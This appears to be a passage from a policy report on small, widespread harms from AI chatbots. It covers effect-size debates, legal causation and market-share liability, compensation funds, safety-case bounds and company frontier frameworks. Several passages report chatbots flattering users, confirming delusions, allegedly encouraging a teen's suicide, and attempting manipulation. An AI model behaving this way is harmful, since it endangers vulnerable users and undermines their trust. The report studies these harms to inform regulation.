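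Abelson's correlation is almost the same size as the one between technology use and teenagers' well-being (about 0.06), which Orben and Przybylski thought too small to justify a change in policy. The comparison is limited because a run stays on the scoreboard, while a bad mood after an evening online may be gone by morning. Funder and Ozer accept that people get used to things and that some effects level off or reverse, but they argue that the consequences can still add up. A worker whose job leaves her slightly more likely to quarrel at home may recover each night, but two years of extra quarrels could damage her marriage.

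Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow went further in 2022 and called small effects "the indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology. They compared psychology with genetics, in which many genes with tiny effects combine to produce a trait, and argued that small effects become important over time and at scale. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, replied that geneticists have a finite list of genes that they can measure accurately, while psychologists have no such list and measure less precisely. In a large enough data set, nearly all psychological variables are slightly correlated, by as much as 0.10 in some fields according to one hypothesis. A correlation of 0.06 in a survey may therefore mean very little, but this objection does not apply to a well-run randomised trial.

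Primbs and colleagues also challenge the use of aspirin as an example of a small effect that matters. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is about 0.03, yet aspirin prevented 85 heart attacks in a sample of 10,845 people. They borrow a comparison with bulletproof vests, which greatly help people who get shot but hardly change the death rate in a population where almost nobody does. Aspirin's average effect is likewise small because most people in the sample would not have had a heart attack anyway. They argue that most psychology experiments recruit people who could all be affected, so a small average effect there may mean a small effect on each person.

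Chatbots are closer to the aspirin case. A trial of ordinary users includes many people who will never ask about suicide or develop a delusion, so a tiny average effect could hide a large effect on a few. That is a reason to study the users who might be strongly affected, but it does not show that any are.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues checked 48 articles that had cited the paper by Götz and colleagues. Thirty-one cited it to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered a reason why the effect might be unimportant. Anvari's team lists ways an effect can grow, such as repetition and spreading to other people, and ways it can shrink, such as habituation and people pushing back. One of their examples is a set of US programmes to strengthen marriages. The designers had relied on research with middle-class couples, and when the programmes reached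 poorer couples, the results were positive at one site, null at six and negative at another.

It therefore seems right that researchers should have to say which of these mechanisms they expect and why, even when they claim that an effect is too small to matter. The evidence on chatbots already shows why a general rule would fail. Most of the opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded over the following months, but the charity kept the donations, so an assumption that effects accumulate would have been right only about the donations.

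The disagreement has since moved towards standards for particular fields. According to Pangea Lab's *“Hot Paper” Spotlight*, *Effect sizes and what to make of them* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2024) proposed either setting better benchmarks for each context or abandoning benchmarks altogether.

### Who should set the limit

A company that sets its own limit has an incentive to set it high. Researchers could agree on one instead. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for doing so with 57 memory researchers, most of whom could name a smallest effect of interest after reading the materials provided. An agreed limit would stop each team from choosing one to suit its results. Memory researchers are experts on which differences matter to theories of memory, but no comparable expertise can settle whether 100 severe cases a year are tolerable. A public body accountable to the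 people at risk should make that decision. Statisticians can tell it how many cases each possible limit would allow and how much the limit would cost to test.

The public body would also have to decide how to count benefits. In the earlier example, chatbots caused 12,000 cases of an illness and prevented 20,000 others. A limit on the net effect would allow the chatbots, whereas a limit of 100 on the cases they cause would prohibit them, even though withdrawing them would leave 8,000 more people ill. A net limit is easier to defend when nobody can tell beforehand who will be harmed, and much harder to defend if the 12,000 are mostly people with a history of psychosis and the 20,000 are mostly not. If the company could prevent the 12,000 cases without losing the benefit, the benefit would not justify failing to prevent them.

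Weighing a benefit in one outcome against harm in another requires someone to decide, for example, how large a reduction in loneliness would justify one more psychotic episode. It is simpler to set a separate limit for each severe harm, and to limit only the harmful direction. Lakens notes that the two limits in an equivalence test can be different distances from zero, so a company does not have to rule out that its chatbot improves people's sleep.

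A limit on the total also has to change as use grows. If the number of users doubled to 2.4 billion, a limit of 100 cases would allow each user only half as much risk. The public body would also have to say whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined, because ten companies that each stayed within it could together cause 1,000 cases a year.

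## Can diffuse harm be traced to one provider among many?

Even if a public body set a limit on total harm, somebody would still have to decide who pays for the harm that occurs. Tort law usually settles this by letting injured people sue whoever caused the injury, but they normally have to prove that a particular defendant caused their injury. This is very hard when a product slightly raises the risk of a common illness, and harder still when several companies sell similar products.

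### From a population to one person

Suppose John Smith worked for ten years with trichloroethylene (TCE), an industrial solvent, and then developed cancer. To win in court, he must establish general causation, meaning TCE can cause his kind of cancer, and specific causation, meaning it caused his. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) explains that courts typically ask whether the cancer would have occurred "but for" the exposure. His lawyers therefore need evidence of what would have happened without the solvent.

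Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for US judges, explain that epidemiology focuses on general causation. Some courts also use it for specific causation. If nothing sets the claimant apart from other exposed patients, the share of those patients' cases that the exposure caused is also the probability that it caused the claimant's. With RR as the relative risk,

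probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A civil claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula gives this only when the RR is above 2. According to the tort law blog Tortini, a handbook for US federal judges gave this RR threshold in 1994. A federal appeals court applied it in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects.

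In the earlier example, chatbots raised the risk of an illness by 4% and caused about 19,600 of a million cases. About 510,000 of the people who fell ill were users, and the probability that a chatbot caused any one user's illness was 3.8%. All of these users would lose in court, and the companies would pay nothing. If the RR were 2.1, the probability would be 52%, and every user who fell ill could win, although 48% of them would have fallen ill anyway.

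### When the formula is too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued that the formula can understate the true probability, because it counts only extra cases and leaves out illnesses that would have come later but that the exposure brought forward.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 non-users and 104 of 10,000 users fall ill within ten years. The formula gives 4/104, or 3.8%. But if chatbots also made 50 of the other 100 cases among users occur several years early, they contributed to 54 of the 104 cases, or 52%, and the ten-year totals would be the same.

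Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers that researchers can calculate the RR separately for each period after the first exposure. In the example, this would show more cases than expected in the early years and fewer later. This works well if the study recorded when each person fell ill. Even then, the same pattern could come from many people falling ill slightly early or a few falling ill much earlier, and the probability of causation would differ between the two cases.

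The formula's result can also be too low if chatbots protect some people. When the risk rises from 10 to 11 in 100,000, the formula gives a probability of 1/11, or 9%. But by Kallus's reasoning, chatbots could have caused all 11 cases, so the true probability is between 9% and 100%.

An average RR can also mislead about a particular claimant. If 1% of users had an RR of 5 and chatbots had no effect on the rest, the overall RR would be 1.04. The probability of causation would be 80% for a vulnerable user and zero for everyone else. Tortini accepts that objections of this kind may be true but points out that the claimant must prove them, for example with a study of the vulnerable group. That is the law, but it means that missing research favours the defendant. With chatbots, the defendant also holds much of the data that such a study would need.

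### Market-share liability

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix as teenagers or young women. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken DES while pregnant sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used national market shares and based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, so a company that had sold DES for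 use in pregnancy could not avoid liability by proving that the mother had taken another brand.

Over many cases, dividing damages by market share makes each company pay for roughly the harm it did, though not specifically to the people it harmed. A company with a fifth of the market pays a fifth of the damages in 1,000 cases instead of all the damages in 200.

American courts have rarely applied market-share liability to products other than DES. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that they have asked whether the products were interchangeable and whether the injury appeared long after use. DES pills shared a formula, but asbestos products contain different kinds and amounts of fibre. In 1997 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to lead paint, because the paint in the house could have dated from any time over a century in which manufacturers entered and left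 the market, and because some lead pigments were more easily absorbed than others. In 2001 New York's highest court refused to extend it to handguns, partly because manufacturers marketed them in different ways. When some products are more dangerous than others, a company's market share doesn't measure the risk it created, so the rule would make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones.

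DES was also an unusually clear case because the cancer was so rare in young women whose mothers had not taken the drug. The daughters knew what had made them ill but not which company had made it. By contrast, someone who becomes depressed after using a chatbot usually knows which company's product they used but cannot show that it caused the depression.

Paying each claimant in proportion to the probability of causation would deal with that problem. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* cites a 1982 article by Delgado that favours this, but adds that courts have not adopted such proposals. If each case of the illness did $50,000 of damage, the 510,000 users would receive about $1,920 each, or about $980 million in total, which equals the damage done in the 19,600 cases.

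Few people would sue individually for $1,920, so claimants would have to sue as a group. The total damages would also depend on a relative risk that researchers can hardly measure. If a confounder such as loneliness accounted for half of the 4% increase, the companies would pay almost twice what they owed.

### Increased risk in British asbestos cases

British judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always caused by asbestos. Many patients had worked for several employers who negligently exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not tell whose fibres had caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords held that such an employer was liable if it had materially increased the patient's risk.

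In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any one of the employers can be made to pay the full damages and must then try to recover the others' shares from them. An employer responsible for 20% of the exposure, which would have paid 20% under *Barker*, can now have to pay everything and bear the loss if the other employers are bankrupt.

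A court can hold a defendant liable for a small increase in risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), exposure to asbestos at work had raised a woman's risk of disease by only 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. That corresponds to a 15% probability that her work caused the disease, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of her daughter.

The judges kept this exception narrow, so it may not help a claimant with an RR of 1.04. In *Barker*, they required the other possible causes to act in the same way as the defendant's. They also continued to approve *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), in which a premature baby had gone blind and excess oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords held that this did not prove that the hospital had caused the blindness.

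Depression is much more like the blindness than like mesothelioma, because it has several possible causes, including bereavement, debt and illness. The closest AI equivalent of the asbestos cases might be one in which a patient refused treatment after three chatbots each confirmed the same false belief about the treatment.

### What would an AI company's share be a share of?

Lior argues that market-share liability would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may appear only years later. The threat of liability would also encourage companies to keep better records. Models from different providers often make the same mistakes, which gives this argument some support.

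But chatbots are much less interchangeable than DES pills. Even one company's models differ in how readily they challenge delusions, and the most flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days. Liability based on a company's market share for all of 2025 would be the same for someone who used ChatGPT during those days as for someone who used it in December. A fair calculation would need each company's share on the dates when the claimant used a chatbot, and a way to divide responsibility if the claimant used several.

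Harm from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is also hard to trace, because their developers often have no record of how many people use them or what the models output. A court could guess these models' share of the harm, or ignore them and make the other providers pay too much.

Courts would also have to decide what to count. Suppose company A has ten times as many users as company B, but B's users send ten times as many messages each, and B's chatbot gives harmful answers ten times as often.

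| What the court counts | Company A | Company B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1 billion | 100 million | 9% |
| Messages a week | 10 billion | 10 billion | 50% |
| Harmful answers a week | 1 million | 10 million | 91% |

The number of harmful answers a company's AI gave is the closest measure of the risk the company created. But if companies counted their own, one that searched its conversations more thoroughly would find more and owe more money. So an outside body would have to run the same classifier on every company's conversations and correct for false alarms.

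The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make the developers, distributors and deployers of a defective AI model jointly liable when their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. It would treat companies that release open weights as manufacturers. Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. These provisions would help someone injured by a single model, but the claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill has no rule for dividing small effects among rival models.

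Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with very many sides. The developer chooses the odds but not any particular answer, and Hilbert holds it responsible for foreseeable bad outcomes. This fits diffuse harm well, because a company can estimate how often its chatbot gives a dangerous answer even if nobody can trace the consequences. But Hilbert also asks whether each company's choices caused the harm, and at an RR of 1.04 a court could not determine that for any individual.

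### What courts had done by late 2026

More than a thousand young people have sued social media companies in California's state courts, which are using a few test cases to guide the rest. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict, in favour of a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. The jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30% (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million.

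The jury could reach this verdict despite the scientific dispute over teenagers and social media, partly because of the legal test. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that K.G.M. had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jurors could accept that her home life had harmed her and still find the companies liable. They heard evidence about one woman's life and did not have to estimate an RR for the population.

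In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies had said they would appeal. No second verdict had followed in the Los Angeles cases by early November. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Snap settled after the next trial had begun, and that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027. The first school district chosen for trial also settled. A district's claim is closer to diffuse harm because it concerns the costs of many students' problems, so a verdict in one of those cases would be more informative about diffuse harm.

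The chatbot cases also concern severe harm to particular people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let the case proceed, with Google still a defendant. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the death.

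In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and supplied instructions. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that he broke its terms of use and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. Both sides can cite the conversations, whereas toxic exposure cases rarely have a comparable record.

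In February 2026 a California court ordered the coordination of 12 such cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. In April a federal judge allowed the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself to continue a related case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling addressed whether two lawsuits over the same deaths could run in parallel, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

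These families can point to a death, a date and a long record of conversations with one product. Someone whose loneliness rose by 0.01 standard deviations has no event to sue over. So even if the families win, a claim for diffuse harm would not be much easier to prove.

State governments have a better route, because consumer protection law generally lets them punish misleading claims without proving that a product injured each user. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states and several other jurisdictions, and more than $1 billion to Texas. The agreements resolve claims under consumer protection and child privacy laws, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denies wrongdoing, and the main settlement still needed a judge's approval when the company announced it.

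Eight states sued OpenAI on similar grounds in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as unfounded claims by OpenAI that its products were safe. But this approach punishes unfounded claims rather than harm, so a company that openly disclosed a small risk to a billion users might owe nothing.

### Levies, funds and duties

A compensation fund can pay people without deciding who injured them. Hilbert cites the American vaccine fund, which raises money from a tax on each dose and presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

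Paying everyone who has the injury works when the injury is rare and recognisable, but would be very wasteful for a common illness with a relative risk of 1.04. A fund that paid $50,000 to each of the 510,000 users who fell ill would spend about $25 billion to compensate for $980 million of harm. For each person a chatbot had harmed, it would also pay about 25 people who would have been ill anyway.

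Funds can instead require a minimum probability of causation but resolve uncertainty in the claimant's favour. A US programme for nuclear weapons workers uses the top of the range of plausible probabilities, so a worker can qualify when the best estimate is well below 50%. For chatbots, this rule would have the odd effect of helping claimants most when the research was imprecise. Better studies that narrowed the range around a relative risk of 1.04 would disqualify all of them.

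A levy can fund programmes instead of paying individuals. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that some of Meta's payments will go to youth mental health programmes, after-school programmes and crisis services. Funding programmes suits diffuse harm better than paying individuals because nobody can identify the victims, though it may help people whom the product never affected.

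If chatbots handled a trillion messages a year, a levy of a tenth of a cent per message would cover the $980 million. But a flat levy would not make chatbots safer, because a company that halved its harmful answers would still pay the same. A charge per harmful answer would reward improvement, but regulators would need to know how much damage each answer does to set the right price.

Regulatory duties avoid the need to trace harm to one provider. A regulator could require every large provider to test for known problems, monitor long conversations and fix what it finds, and could fine those that do not, whether or not anyone can prove an injury. Hilbert notes that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart can evaluate models but cannot order a recall, and proposes an agency with stronger powers. The value of a duty to test depends on the quality of the tests, however, and tests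 that judge one answer at a time can miss harm that develops slowly.

Meta's settlement imposes duties of this kind, including an independent auditor and a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. NPR reports that the limit will fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, and about $5 billion of Meta's payment also depends on its rivals settling. The states accepted that a company may lose users if it alone restricts its product. A chatbot company that made its product less flattering could also lose users, so a duty is more likely to last if it binds all the main providers.

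## How could a safety case put an upper limit on an aggregate effect?

A regulator that wants companies to keep harm below a limit needs a way to judge a product before the harm happens. Dangerous industries often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since written safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have added them to their safety policies.

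A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a safety case template for cyberattacks that uses only evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks. The template does not explain why the tests would have revealed a novel attack.

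AI developers usually make yes-or-no claims, for example that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe an alternative, in which the developer claims that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than a stated percentage. This claim is weaker, so the developer can be more confident in it. For an aggregate effect, the claim could take this form:

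*Used by up to 1.2 billion people a week, this version of the chatbot adds at most X cases of outcome Y per year, compared with what its users would otherwise have done, with 95% confidence.*

If the developer left out the ceiling on users, the claim could become false as the product grew, even if the chatbot did not change. The 95% and the X measure different things. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. X corresponds to the forecast, and the 95% to the forecaster's record. A public body should choose a tolerable X, but the developer has to show that the product stays below it.

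### A chain of smaller claims

Nobody can measure X directly, so the developer has to calculate it from quantities that somebody can measure or limit:

added cases ≤ users × share exposed × added risk per exposed person + added cases among vulnerable users

A trial provides an estimate of the added risk per person. The developer then has to increase that estimate to allow for repeated use and for effects on other people.

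| Link | What the developer has to show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The number of users will stay below a ceiling | Audited counts without duplicate accounts, and a forecast for the year |
| Exposure | Only a certain share of users use the chatbot in the way that might cause harm | Conversation records, corrected for false alarms |
| Effect | A month of such use changes the outcome by no more than a stated amount | A randomised trial |
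| Retention | A year of use multiplies that effect by no more than a stated factor | Randomised groups followed for a year or longer |
| Interference | Effects on other people increase the total by no more than a stated factor | Trials that randomise whole schools or regions |
| Vulnerable users | Added cases among people at much higher risk stay below a separate limit | A trial of those people, or their medical records |

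The upper limit needs a separate term for vulnerable users because an ordinary trial includes too few of them to measure how they are affected. If they were 1 user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 people per group would have about ten of them in each.

### Why finding nothing does not set the limit

Suppose a trial with 10,000 people per group finds a difference of exactly zero in loneliness. The standard error is 0.014 standard deviations (SD), so the 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of about 0.028 SD. If loneliness scores follow a normal curve and an increase of that size applied to all 1.2 billion users, it would move about 1.9 million more people past a cut-off 2 SD above the average.

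The trial's best estimate is that no one has been harmed. The upper limit is 1.9 million people because it has to include any harm the trial did not rule out. A developer concerned only with harm could instead use a one-sided 95% limit of 0.023 SD, which would still allow for about 1.5 million people harmed.

Feakins and colleagues object to a similar step in AI safety cases, in which a system counts as safe because its developer found no problems in pre-release testing. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. They want developers to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

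A different calculation applies to rare events. If each user has a probability p of an event in a year, the chance of seeing none in n user-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so researchers who observe no events can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. By this rule, supporting the earlier limit of about 8 in 100 million per user takes 36 million user-years without an event. If one event occurred, the upper limit would be 4.7/n, and researchers would need about 57 million user-years.

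The rule also assumes that researchers learn of every event. If they heard about only one in five, they would need 180 million user-years. And it works only for events that a chatbot alone could cause, or that someone can reliably attribute to it. If an illness affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, 36 million users would have about 3,600 cases a year even if the chatbot were harmless.

### Putting numbers into the chain

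Suppose 10% of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users, or 120 million people, use it for company, and the developer wants to limit how many of them it makes severely lonely, meaning that they score more than 2 SD above the average for loneliness. The developer runs a four-week trial with 10,000 people per group and finds no difference between the groups, so the upper limit on the effect is 0.028 SD.

In the earlier model of retention, if 90% of the accumulated effect survives each week, the effect after a year is about three times the effect after four weeks. The developer also adds 25% for interference, such as lonely users no longer calling their friends. The limit becomes 0.028 × 3 × 1.25, or 0.105 SD. An effect of that size would make about 760,000 of the 120 million people severely lonely.

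A further 1.2 million users are especially vulnerable. The developer tests 1,000 of them in each group and finds that 20% of each group are severely lonely. The upper limit on the difference is 3.5 percentage points, which adds 42,000 people to the overall limit. The developer can claim that the chatbot makes no more than about 800,000 people severely lonely in total.

That is a very weak claim for two trials that found no harm, but the calculation shows where better evidence would help most. If 99% of the effect survived each week instead of 90%, the limit would rise to more than 3 million people, so a longer trial would help this developer more than a better count of users. Quadrupling the number of people in the main trial would halve its upper limit, but would not show how much of the effect survives each week.

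### How uncertainty multiplies

If the best estimate for each of five links could be too low by a factor of two, multiplying the five upper limits would give a total 32 times the best estimate (2⁵). That is too cautious if the errors are independent, because an estimate that is too low for one link will often be offset by one that is too high for another. If the errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, and each factor of two is a one-sided 95% limit, the 95% limit for the product is only about 4.7 times the best estimate. This shortcut does not work when a trial's best estimate is zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. The developer would then have to simulate the whole chain many times, drawing each link from its range of plausible values.

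Some doubts are about whether a link in the argument is sound, rather than about the size of a number. For example, the trial may have tested a version of the chatbot that behaves differently from the one people use. Such errors do not cancel out, and one can invalidate the whole case. If each of the six links had a 95% chance of being sound and they failed independently, there would be only a 74% chance that all six were sound. To raise that to 95%, each link would need about a 99.1% chance of being sound.

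Barrett and colleagues found the same problem when they examined a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. It had seven components, and each needed a probability of 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the claim. They expect developers to find it very hard to reach such confidence, particularly in judgements about the future. A complete safety case would have many more components.

Higher confidence is easy to reach for links in the argument that depend only on sampling, because a 99% confidence interval is about a third wider than a 95% interval from the same trial. It is harder for links that depend on judgement, such as the claim that effects on friends add no more than 25%, because recruiting more people would not show whether the researchers had considered every way in which friends are affected.

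Barrett and colleagues suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound and fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. But a survey of current users and an analysis of their conversations would both miss people who had stopped using the chatbot because it harmed them, so arguments based on these two sources could easily fail together.

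### Other ways to limit the harm

Since the full chain may give a limit too loose to be useful, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one. This comparison is the easiest to make because the company can randomly assign millions of users to the two models. With 10 million people per group, an estimated difference of exactly zero would have an upper limit of about 0.0009 SD. But like any A/B test, the comparison covers only what companies record at that scale, such as time spent chatting, and it misses any harm that the two models share. The benchmark also has to stay fixed, or small increases could add up over successive models.

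A staged release gives the new model to a small group first and enlarges the group only if the results are good enough. The table shows the upper limit a developer could claim for 1.2 billion users under the rule of three if no cases occurred, counting each stage separately.

| Stage | Users | Duration | User-years | Upper limit at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 million | 1 month | 100,000 | 36,000 cases a year |
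| 2 | 12 million | 3 months | 3 million | 1,200 cases a year |
| 3 | 120 million | 4 months | 40 million | 90 cases a year |

A staged release also limits the harm done while the company is still learning. Even if the true rate were the highest one consistent with the first stage's results, the second stage would cause about 90 cases before anyone saw its results, whereas an immediate full release would cause 36,000 in a year.

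But the stages take eight months in total, and companies often replace their models sooner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, already described more frequent releases as a reason to prefer tests that it can automate. The 40 million user-years also do not show what happens to someone after two years of use, because they were collected over four months and include no one who has used the model for longer than that.

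The company should write its stopping rule before the release begins. The rule should specify the outcome, the number of cases that would halt the release, who has to halt it and how often the company will check the results. If a company tests for harm five times at the 5% level each time, a harmless model has about a 14% chance of failing at least once. A company could also exploit repeated checks by waiting until chance pushes the upper limit below the target and then announcing success. Using a 1% error rate for each of five planned checks would keep the total error rate at or below 5%.

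According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and protects against misuse and misaligned behaviour after public release. These safeguards address models that escape control or help attackers, rather than small effects such as users growing slightly lonelier.

After a full release, the company can keep a holdout group on the old model. If it surveyed 120,000 people in the holdout and 120,000 others and found no difference in loneliness, the upper limit on the effect would be 0.008 SD. An effect of that size across all users could still move about 520,000 people past the cut-off of 2 SD. A holdout is therefore better for discovering slow harm than for ruling it out. Repeating the survey each year would also provide evidence on retention.

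A developer can also limit the chatbot's behaviour instead of its effects on people. For instance, it could prevent the chatbot from raising political topics unprompted or urging users to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Reviewers can check such limits by reading conversations. Google DeepMind (2026) measures how often its models attempt manipulation and how well the attempts work. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce harm even if nobody knew how well they work.

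Limits on behaviour seem most practical for harms whose causes people understand. If a chatbot never tells users to stop taking a medicine, no one can be harmed by that advice. But these limits don't prevent the effects of harmless-looking behaviour, such as a friendly conversation that replaces a call to a friend. The company would still need trials and a holdout for those effects.

### What developers and regulators require

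None of the main documents on AI persuasion sets a limit on the total of many small effects. Google comes closest, with a threshold for harmful manipulation that it added to its safety policy in 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version of that policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for it.

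A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case before public release. Google may consider how widely it will release the model when judging the remaining risk, but only at this stage. A model that moved a billion people's opinions by 0.01 SD would hardly count as substantially changing anyone's beliefs, and Google treats a model below all its thresholds as acceptable. The policy therefore excludes small effects without considering how many users they reach.

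OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in an earlier version of its framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the highest threshold for persuasion, which was a model able to persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief. That again describes the strength of the effect on one person. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in April 2025. It said that it would handle the risk through its usage policies and misuse investigations, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

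OpenAI also said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which one it failed. The criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A diffuse harm could be that large, for instance if the 12,000 extra cases a year in the earlier example were deaths. But those deaths would occur one at a time over a year, and the company could probably reduce them by changing the chatbot, so the last criterion would tend to exclude them.

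Fortune (2025) reported that one critic called the decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, while an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. thezvi agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. The researcher makes a good point about testing, and it applies even more to small effects, which a company may be unable to detect until millions of people are using the product. This is a reason to require monitoring after release, with a limit stated beforehand.

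OpenAI has since had to consider manipulation again because of European law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but not for manipulation. It considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release. The section on manipulation sets no limit for the monitoring to check. The framework's definition of these risks includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in "a single incident". Diffuse harm would never meet that test, though the definition also covers other severe harm.

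In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised further changes to its Preparedness Framework after its models became more capable of cyberattacks. The announcement concerned security, monitoring and misaligned behaviour, and did not mention persuasion.

The European rules come from a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess the likelihood and severity of four risks, including harmful manipulation, and keep reducing each risk until it is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that providers must write scenarios of how each risk could arise, and look for other risks to public health and society's well-being.

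The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL quotes, covers harm that can be "propagated at scale". A regulator could reasonably read this to include many small effects. But each provider assesses its own model and decides what is acceptable, so ten providers could each find their share acceptable without anyone considering the total. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code also applies only to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A company that builds a companion app on another company's model has no duties under it, even if the app's reminders and flattery cause most of the harm.

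*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also measures persuasion one conversation at a time. It tested ten models on how well they could change another model's opinion. They succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts, with any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. In a separate voting test, they changed the other model's choice in 65.3% to 94.4% of attempts.

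Liu and colleagues name manipulation of a whole society as a risk but do not estimate its size. Their new results could not supply the effect for the chain, because a language model may be far easier to persuade than a person. Their proposed remedy reduced average opinion shifts by 62.36% in one model and 48.94% in another, but it trains models to resist persuasion and does not protect people. Google DeepMind's experiments provide more useful evidence for the effect link, because its researchers randomly assign people to an AI model or to a baseline without AI, then measure their attitudes and behaviour. Putting an upper limit on the total effect would take much larger experiments and longer follow-up.

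### Unmeasured outcomes and false precision

A developer can put an upper limit only on outcomes it thought to measure. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because it had no specific test for flattery. Measuring something broad, such as all hospital admissions, would capture some unexpected harms. But admissions are common for other reasons, so the limit would be much looser than one for a single rare illness.

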